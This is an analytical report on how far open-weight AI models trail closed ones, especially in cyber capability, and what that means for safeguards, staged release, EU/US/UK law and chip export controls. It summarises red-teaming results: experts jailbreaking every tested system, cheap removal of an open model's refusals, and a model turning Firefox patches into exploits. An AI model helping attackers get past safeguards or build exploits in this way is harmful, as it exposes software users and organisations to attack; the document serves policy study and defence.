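Estimates can differ widely even within a single analysis. WeirdML's developers found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and by eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks.

Their rule divides each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a level to when an open model does. When one pair of models accounts for several levels, they count it once. On the invented data for Open P and Open Q, this gives lags of 8, 4, 10 and 4 months, an average of 6.5, compared with four months under the backward rule and nine under the forward rule. AISI's July method would therefore probably have produced shorter lags from the same 17 benchmarks, though the difference between public and private would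 remain.

The obvious explanation for a longer lag on private tests is that developers tune open models for well-known benchmarks, but the way private tests are run can also contribute. To keep the questions secret, testers often run a Chinese developer's open model on another company's servers. Those companies sometimes set models up badly, which lowers the score and lengthens the measured lag.

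CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 avoid that problem. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the set-up. It then ran SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing reported bugs in well-known projects, and PortBench, a private test of rewriting a command-line tool in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the public test and 41.7% on the private one. The table gives the closed models' scores and, in brackets, how many times higher their odds of success were than GLM-5.2's.

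| Closed model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% (2.2) | 60.7% (2.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% (1.4) | 78.0% (5.0) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% (2.8) | 80.1% (5.6) |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were much further ahead on the private test, as the tuning explanation predicts, but Opus 4.8 was not when compared using odds. The ratios are rough because PortBench measures the share of test cases a program passes. Rewriting a whole tool is also a bigger job than fixing one bug, so task length could explain some of the difference. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

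When GLM-5.3 launched, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reported that it scored 84.5% on the public benchmark CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). By that measure, GLM-5.3 did not trail Mythos 5, a model from June, but Epoch AI's cyber index, which draws on more tests, places it below models from April.

Still, tuning does not explain all of GLM-5.3's improvement. Z.ai reported that the model's score on ExploitBench had more than doubled to 54.4%, though Z.ai counted anything the model achieved in any of three versions of a task's result. Japan's AI Safety Institute then also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

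The lag of eight to ten months is uncertain. Some of the "private" benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI had access to problems from one of them, the mathematics test FrontierMath, which could have raised OpenAI's scores and made the gap look larger. The analysis also leaves out score levels that an untested model might have reached first. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the decisions about which levels to leave out, and the developers overruled some of them.

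### Long tasks

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on short tasks and almost seven months on a cyber range. This is the best evidence that open models fall further behind on long tasks. The security company Irregular has since tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That is consistent with AISI's finding, but the lag in months can't be calculated without a matching closed model.

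Task length cannot be the whole explanation. WeirdML's developers found the largest gap on reasoning benchmarks, and their private set includes short puzzles such as those in SimpleBench and ARC-AGI. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so privacy may explain that gap.

Test privacy can also explain only part of the difference. AISI built its own cyber tests, which makes them hard to tune for, yet GLM-5.2 trailed by only four months on the short ones. The evidence is consistent with both tuning, which raises open models' scores on well-known benchmarks, and a separate weakness on long tasks. No published study shows how many months each contributes.

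### Cyber against general capability

In 2025 open models trailed closed ones by more at hacking than at answering questions. Kimi K2 Thinking came within about three percentage points of GPT-5 on graduate-level science questions (83.8% against 86.9%) and slightly beat it on one of two mathematics tests. On the cyber benchmark Cybench, however, GPT-5's odds of success were about four times as high. K2 Thinking also scored below Claude Opus 4 on both cyber benchmarks, although Opus 4 was more than five months older.

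By mid-2026 that weakness had largely gone. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability with a model from February and its overall ability with one from December, so its cyber lag was about two months shorter than its general lag. Z.ai may have trained it more heavily on programming and security than on other subjects. Open models are no longer reliably further behind in cyber than in general ability. The difference between AISI's two ranges does not show how general and cyber capability compare, because the ranges come from different models, tests and rules.

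### Narrowing or widening

AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in cyber capabilities narrowed between 2025 and July 2026. WeirdML's developers found that the gap in general capabilities was smallest around January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. Both findings can be right if open models caught up in hacking but fell further behind in other areas. CAISI's results for K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 fit this explanation.

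AISI claimed in December 2025 that the general gap had narrowed over two years. The WeirdML result conflicts with this claim only for the months after January 2025.

It is hard to tell how much the general gap has grown since then. The low point is largely due to one model, DeepSeek-R1, which quickly matched OpenAI's o1-preview. Because both models appear in many benchmarks, the public and private results are not fully independent evidence of a trend. R1 may have caught up unusually fast, in which case the later lags are a return to normal.

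There is no clear sign that the gap widened within 2026. CAISI evaluated V4-Pro in April and found it about eight months behind overall, while GLM-5.2, two months later, was about six months behind. On cyber tasks, Lyptus Research estimated that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, AISI estimated four months for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, and Epoch AI's scores imply about four months for GLM-5.3 at its launch. One company made all three GLM models, but a different organisation tested each one, so the fall from 5.7 months to four may be due to differences in method.

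### Chemistry, biology and other dangerous capabilities

Neither AISI nor anyone else appears to have published an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in chemistry or biology. There also appear to be no published scores for leading open models on tests of dangerous biological skills, such as planning or troubleshooting the recovery of a virus.

The closest results come from CAISI's general science tests, which mix biology and chemistry with physics. On FrontierScience, which uses problems in the style of international science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5, 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. The standard errors are about three points, so noise could readily explain all of these gaps except the one with Mythos Preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Opus 4.8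 and about four points below GPT-5.5.

Open models therefore seem close to closed ones in textbook science. This is weak evidence of how they compare in laboratory work, where a model has to notice what went wrong in an experiment and suggest a fix. CAISI has a set of sensitive biology questions, but it scores whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is correct, so a model could score high with detailed but wrong answers.

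AISI has not calculated a lag for self-replication or persuasion either, although its December 2025 report includes results for open models on both.

AISI could use its existing tests to estimate how far open models trail closed ones in biology. It has tested successive closed models on its chemistry and biology questions since 2023. It would need to give the same questions to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro and find the closed model with the nearest score. The lag could be shorter than the cyber lag, since open and closed models have such similar science scores. It could also be much longer for an open model whose developer had filtered dangerous biology out of the training data.

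## What a short lag does to the value of safeguards on closed models

Suppose a company releases a closed model that can break into a typical small firm's network, and its safeguards stop criminals from using it that way. Five months later, another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable open model. A criminal can now download that model, strip out its refusals and attack the firm. The closed model's safeguards then do little to protect the firm, and their main effect has been to delay the attack by five months.

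AISI largely accepts this reasoning. In its December 2025 report, it says that ensuring strong safeguards on every model with a given capability is very difficult, because the cost of building such a model keeps falling. But strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which misuse becomes cheap and easy, which gives defenders an adaptation buffer, or time to prepare.

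The value of the delay depends on whether the closed model's safeguards hold until the open model arrives, whether attackers then switch to the open model, and what defenders do in the meantime.

### The origin of the adaptation buffer

The term comes from Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group. *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, presents the concept as hers. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards.

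Toner doubts that this can work for more than a couple of years. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She proposes using the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it.

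The buffer is not the same as the lag. Toner starts it when defenders can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it. AISI ends it when malicious actors can use the capability in practice, which may be some time after an open release. So

buffer = W + L + U,

where W is the warning before the first closed model has the capability, L is the lag, and U is the time attackers need to put the open model to use. With two months of warning, a five-month lag and one month for attackers to get started, defenders have eight months. If they notice the capability only after the closed model's release, W is negative and the buffer shrinks.

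Toner suggests lengthening the buffer through better forecasts and limited delays to open releases. For cyber, her examples of how to use it include training critical infrastructure operators and planning for recovery from large attacks. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already proposed preparing for a capability to spread to a given extent, with measures to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage.

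She also warns that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3 shows how that could happen, because it greatly improved a model that anyone could already download.

### How well closed safeguards hold

By December 2025, AISI's experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested. This took them 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours for a later one, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The experts' jailbreaks produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

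Both times are for requests about biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. AISI often got other kinds of request through much more easily, so the seven-hour figure probably overstates how well closed models resisted requests for help with hacking. More capable models are also not necessarily harder to break. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

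Seven hours is very little compared with a lag of several months. An attacker who can get past the closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open model, so

delay = min(J, L),

where J is the time the attacker needs to get past the safeguards and L is the lag. The table uses invented values of J and the midpoints of AISI's two cyber estimates, 8 months for most of 2025 and 5.5 months for July 2026.

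| Attacker | Time to get past safeguards | Delay with an 8-month lag | Delay with a 5.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Moderately skilled | 6 months | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| Novice | never succeeds | 8 months | 5.5 months |

Safeguards mostly delay people with little skill, and those people's potential victims lose the most protected time when the lag shortens. Stronger safeguards help by making more attackers wait for open-weight models to catch up. AISI measured only the time needed to find a jailbreak. An attacker who wants to use one for weeks must also keep the developer from noticing and then fixing the weakness or closing the account, so J for a long campaign could be much more than seven hours.

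Some closed models have probably become harder to break since AISI's tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that pass suspicious requests to a weaker model. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. One may still exist, and those hours are not comparable with AISI's seven because the testers may have been less skilled than AISI's staff.

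Other developers' safeguards are weaker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai tested two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found each easy to break, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks across the two. Attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to break. If a poorly defended closed model reaches a dangerous capability before any open model does, attackers don't have to wait for an open one, and the lag between open and closed models overstates how long safeguards delay them.

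### Whether attackers would switch to open models

The largest open models need expensive servers, which might keep some criminals on closed services. But an attacker can pay a company that hosts open models. Epoch AI used such providers when it built attacks on the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model of August 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that no provider, including Z.ai, blocked the work. Epoch AI had described the task as a security exercise, but it says its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

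Someone who wants privacy has to run the model alone and may need to remove its refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, which an organised group could afford, though the work also takes some skill. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (Saxe) describes a criminal economy that already includes markets for hacking tools and brokers who sell access to victims' networks. One skilled seller there could prepare an open model and rent it to many buyers who could not have prepared it themselves.

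However, some attackers have used closed models even though open ones were available. Saxe points to two Anthropic reports of attackers misusing Claude, one of them about an espionage campaign in which AI did much of the hacking. A closed service is easy to set up, and in 2025 it was also well ahead of any open model at hacking. Safeguards on a closed model therefore keep some value after an open model matches it. They still stop people who don't bother to switch, and monitoring can show the developer what attackers are trying to do. This value will shrink as hosted open models become equally convenient.

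### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards

In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, which they consider comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do.

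Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments think open models are dangerous. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes the commercial interests in the dispute, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for more open American models. Nvidia also stands to gain, since people need chips to run them. Epoch AI met no refusals, which supports Anthropic's finding about GLM-5.3. The finding about Claude is narrow, because a model that resists simple techniques might not resist AISI's experts.

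According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But anyone who runs a private copy can remove all of these protections, so they would have delayed a capable group only briefly even if GLM-5.3 had resisted all of Anthropic's attacks.

Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 also helps defenders. Z.ai says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium or high severity. It also argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software should not have to depend on a few closed developers for such tools. Hugging Face has already used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself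 when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web.

An open release starts a second round of preparation, this time by defenders who had no access to the closed model. They have no head start, because attackers get the model on the same day.

### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a large attempt to use the months before a capability became widely available. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave only about 50 partners access so they could find and fix flaws in important software, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so the original partners had a head start of just over four months, while organisations that had to wait for Fable 5 in June had about two months.

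Within a month, the project had found more than 10,000 flaws that it rated high or critical. The table tracks the flaws in open-source software, with figures from ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

| Flaws in open-source software, by late May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Initially rated high or critical | 6,202 |
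| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,726 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 |
| Confirmed as fixed | 97 |

The model found flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. Six weeks after the project began, maintainers had fixed 6% of the flaws reported to them. At that rate, fixing them all would take about two years. It would probably take less time, because many of the reports must have been only days or weeks old then. Still, maintainers would have had to work several times faster to finish before GLM-5.3 arrived.

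Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds the small number of fixes odd and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures they cannot check. He also disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic says it is holding back details until users have had time to update, since publishing them sooner would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how much the head start achieved.

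Most organisations cannot find flaws in the software they use, so they have to prepare in other ways. The National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged them to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences, advice that the AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated with its July 2026 estimate. Basic measures include installing updates promptly, limiting what each account can do and keeping backups offline. None of these requires knowing which flaw an attacker will use. They also suit the threat from Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI found could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. A firm with the money and staff can do a good deal within four to seven months to stop being an easy target.

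### When a fix helps the attacker

Finding flaws early can also expose users. When developers publish a fix in a program's source code, an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong, then attack people who have not received the update. Security researchers call the time between publishing a fix and delivering it the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to take rare skill and a lot of time.

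In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work. It gave the model a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information publicly available on the day that version came out. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, describes security fixes as ordinary improvements at this stage, so the model had to recognise which changes fixed security flaws. It then had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

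GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first success.

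The published fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent versions, which also required a separate flaw that Mozilla did not know about. Epoch AI reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 failed to break into Google Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

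A closed model had already shown much of this ability. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The success rates do not show that GLM-5.3 is better, because Epoch AI let GLM-5.3 choose which fixes to use. But within months of Anthropic's tests, anyone could download a model that could turn Firefox fixes into attacks.

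Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If a fix becomes public at the start of a weekly cycle and an attacker needs 12 to 48 hours to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for another five to six and a half days, or longer if they put off the update. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the months after Mythos Preview. Hospitals and factories are especially at risk because they often cannot stop equipment to update it.

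A lag of four to seven months is long compared with a browser's release cycle but short compared with the time needed to replace old equipment. That gives a software maker time to start releasing updates more often, or to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. These changes protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Repairing known flaws also helps, but every new fix creates another patch gap, however long the lag is.

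### Whether the delay is worth its cost

One response to a short lag is to spend less effort on safeguards. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments focus on cybersecurity instead of strong guardrails.

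Safeguards also burden honest users. Bansal reports that Fable 5 hands fewer than 5% of requests to its weaker fallback model, but some of these are false alarms. Security staff probably get more false alarms than other users because their work resembles an attacker's. Anthropic tries to limit the burden by completely blocking only uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. If the safeguards' benefit lasts only five months, even a modest burden on honest users may outweigh it.

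The opposite response is that a short lag makes each month of delay more valuable, which is plausible if defenders fix the most dangerous problems first. Suppose they repair a quarter of their remaining weaknesses every month. They would have repaired 79% after five and a half months and 90% after eight. Shortening the lag from eight months to five and a half cuts it by almost a third but loses only about an eighth of the repairs, so the average month of delay achieves more.

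But some work has no value until it is finished. If a hospital needs six months to replace vulnerable equipment, an eight-month lag gives it enough time, while a lag of five and a half months leaves it exposed. Two more weeks would then let it finish in time, but they would not help if the replacement took two years. Whether each month becomes more valuable as the lag shrinks therefore depends on how close defenders are to finishing something useful.

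The size of the harm matters too. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) had argued that an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, because he saw little public evidence of major harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. In late October, after a wave of disclosures of serious flaws that some called "Black October", he still largely held this view but was more nervous. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

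This evidence does not show how valuable delay is. The calm after GLM-5.3's release may mean that safeguards had never prevented much harm, or that defenders had used the preceding months well. The wave of disclosures is also ambiguous, because both defenders and attackers use AI to find flaws. A longer record of actual attacks, with evidence of which models the attackers used, would be more informative.

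The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest for closed models that an open one has already matched, and weakest for the newest closed models. A shorter lag lets developers relax safeguards on each model sooner, but the newest models don't necessarily need less protection, since faster progress can keep them as far ahead in capability as before. In December 2026, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, on three of AISI's cyber ranges. Blocking hacking requests to Fable 5 therefore probably withholds less from attackers than blocking them on GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed AISI's hardest range in every run.

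## What the lag means for release and export policy

The only practical conclusion the AI Security Institute (AISI) draws from its July 2026 estimate is that cyber defenders have little time to prepare. It proposes no rule on which models developers may publish. AISI describes the challenge as balancing the benefits of open weights with security, says that no current approach guarantees safety, and refers readers to its earlier work on managing the risks.

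### AISI's options for managing the risk

That earlier work covers measures in training, safeguarding, auditing and access. The AI Security Institute (AISI) rated each measure, and calls the ratings its technical staff's best guesses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) covers many of the same measures in more detail. Four of its authors work at AISI.

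| Stage | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Filters make mistakes, and users can supply the missing information |
| Training | Train the model to resist tampering | A few dozen examples can undo it |
| Safeguarding | Supply content filters with the model | Users can switch them off |
| Auditing | Let testers retrain the model as an attacker would | Testers have no standard set of attacks |
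| Access | Release in stages, or check who the users are | Neither gives any control after the weights are public |
| After release | Trace copies, or replace the model with a safer one | Existing copies keep working |

AISI ranks training-data filtering and full-access audits above the other measures, because filtering reduces the danger of a release and audits show how large that danger is.

The main evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers removed text related to biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, as an attacker would, using up to 300 million tokens of it. Filtering resisted this more than ten times as well as defences added after training, and the models lost no measurable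 ability in other subjects.

These models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filters. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a textbook or scientific paper. An attacker could give a model similar texts through a search tool, though a model that knows nothing about a subject may search badly, as a human novice would.

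Other results are mixed. OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot removed security exercises from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model completed perhaps two fewer tasks out of 21 as a result, which suggests that the effect on hacking is small.

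In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the training data took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, but the filter also removed many harmless documents.

Full-access audits address the risk that an attacker will retrain a model before using it, which ordinary tests miss because they question the model as its developer released it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing for this risk before release. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and found that the result was still weaker than its closed model, o3. AISI's July comparison did not include such retraining.

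### Staged release and the delay of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer gives access to selected testers, then to paying customers through an API, and finally to everyone. At each stage it can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Researchers have also proposed technical stages between closed and open release. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data between the two parts slows the model down. A developer could also encrypt the whole model so that no one else can prepare inputs for it, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

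Z.ai used the simplest kind of staging in August 2026, when it presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. It said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai then missed its announced date and published the weights on 28 August. Z.ai described the delay as two extra weeks of security assessment, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

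Z.ai explained in its documentation that it was worried because GLM-5.3's hacking ability had developed faster than expected, most of all in the later stages of an attack. On a test called ExploitGym, the model scored 105 with a two-hour limit, against 29 for GLM-5.2.

The delay added a little over a tenth to GLM-5.3's lag of about four months. It did not produce effective safeguards, since simple techniques bypassed them in most of Anthropic's tests in September. An assessment can still be useful if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result, for example by keeping the weights private. Z.ai's licence includes a milder control, which requires a security review before an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue can offer GLM-5.3 as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies but not smaller hosting firms, and criminals will ignore it.

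Moonshot also waited until the month after launch to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose cyber-offensive capabilities it had reduced, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If such waits become common, it will matter more whether analysts measure the lag to a model's launch or to the release of its weights.

### Whether to restrict release above a threshold

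A stricter policy would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that can do certain dangerous things, such as taking over a defended company network by itself. The main argument for it is that open release is irreversible, while the public loses only some months of benefit if a harmless model is kept closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that open-sourcing has brought large net benefits for most software, but argues that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

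Opponents reply that releasing an open model adds little risk if attackers can already download a similar one. AISI's data allow a rough estimate of how much difference withholding one model would make. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open model when Z.ai released it in mid-June 2026. On 27 July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which did better on both of the tests that AISI and CAISI ran. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, it would therefore have delayed public access to that level of hacking ability by about six weeks. The delay from a single developer's decision depends on how soon the next comparable open model arrives, not on the lag behind closed models.

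Judging each release by its added risk overlooks how small increases add up. GLM-5.2 was only somewhat better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, and K3 only somewhat better than GLM-5.2, so each developer could have argued that its model changed little. But between June and November, the best open model went from stalling a third of the way through The Last Ones to matching Claude Mythos 5 on harder networks. A rule that compares each model with the last open one might never block a release. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it works only if every developer near it complies.

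A threshold would also sacrifice defensive and commercial uses of open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, and many companies prefer cheap Chinese models to more powerful American ones, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). If the threshold were high, the loss would be smaller than these examples suggest, since an open model just below it would still serve most businesses. Security teams would lose the most, because they want the ability the rule would restrict.

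Some American proposals would restrict the use of Chinese models but not their publication. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, argues that a US ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and damage safety talks with Beijing, while everyone else could still download the models. The argument is convincing on security, because a criminal abroad could still use a banned model to attack an American hospital, while the hospital's own staff would not be allowed to use it. A ban might still make sense for other reasons, such as fear of hidden flaws in the models, but the lag is not evidence for or against those reasons.

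*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the middle position that developers should publish models where the risks are manageable and governments should pay for public preparedness. This is close to AISI's own position, but it leaves open the hard question of who decides whether a risk is manageable, and by what test.

### The law in the EU, the US and the UK

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for open-weight models. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation requirement, unless the model carries "systemic risk". In that case Article 55 also requires them to test the model with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

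The EU AI Act does not forbid publishing an open-weight model with dangerous cyber skills. However, the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers for safeguards that withstand both jailbreaks and retraining, and that take the method of release into account. No known safeguard meets that standard for such a model. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, but for open weights this can only stop new downloads from the developer's page.

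The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 was V3 with further training that used little computing by comparison. So the open model that came within 4.3 months of the closed frontier in January 2025 would have escaped the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, and a lag measured on dangerous skills would be better evidence for that than a count of operations.

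American federal policy has favoured open release. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep watching for dangerous capabilities. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told agencies to encourage open models, partly because American ones could become a worldwide standard.

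US export law generally does not apply to published software and technology, so it restricts closed models more easily than open ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights. It exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The lag would therefore have determined how long each closed model stayed controlled, because the restriction would have ended once an open model overtook it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

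Controls on closed models returned in some form in 2026. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that by mid-July the US had lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards. The administration was also considering action against foreign open models. Five days after Kimi K3's launch, SiliconANGLE published *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

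The UK appears to have no law specific to open weights, and AISI has no power to delay a release. A British rule on publishing weights would have little direct effect on the lag because the leading open models come from companies in China.

### Chip controls

Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Supporters expect the controls to lengthen open models' lag behind closed ones, because Chinese developers train most of the leading open models and need computing power to keep up. Critics point out that the lag shrank from well over a year to about four months in the two years after the controls began.

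A simple model shows how large an effect to expect. "Effective compute" combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the follower always has 1/k as much, and capability depends on nothing else. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lag in months = 12 × log k ÷ log G.

If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a follower with half the leader's effective compute is 3.6 months behind, one with a third is 5.7 months behind and one with a tenth is 12 months behind. A control that halves a developer's computing power would add 3.6 months to its lag, whatever the lag was before.

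AISI's estimates cannot settle the dispute over export controls, because nobody has measured the lag in a world without them. In an invented example, a lag of five and a half months might have been two months without the controls, or still five and a half. An effect of three or four months would be about as large as the spread within AISI's own estimates.

The timing of the lag is also poor evidence that export controls fail. Developers can train for years on chips they bought before a restriction took effect, or rent computing power abroad. They may also have obtained restricted chips. White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios said in July 2026 that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026) in *White House*, but the commentary on Kimi K3 said several days later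 that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot had publicly addressed the allegation.

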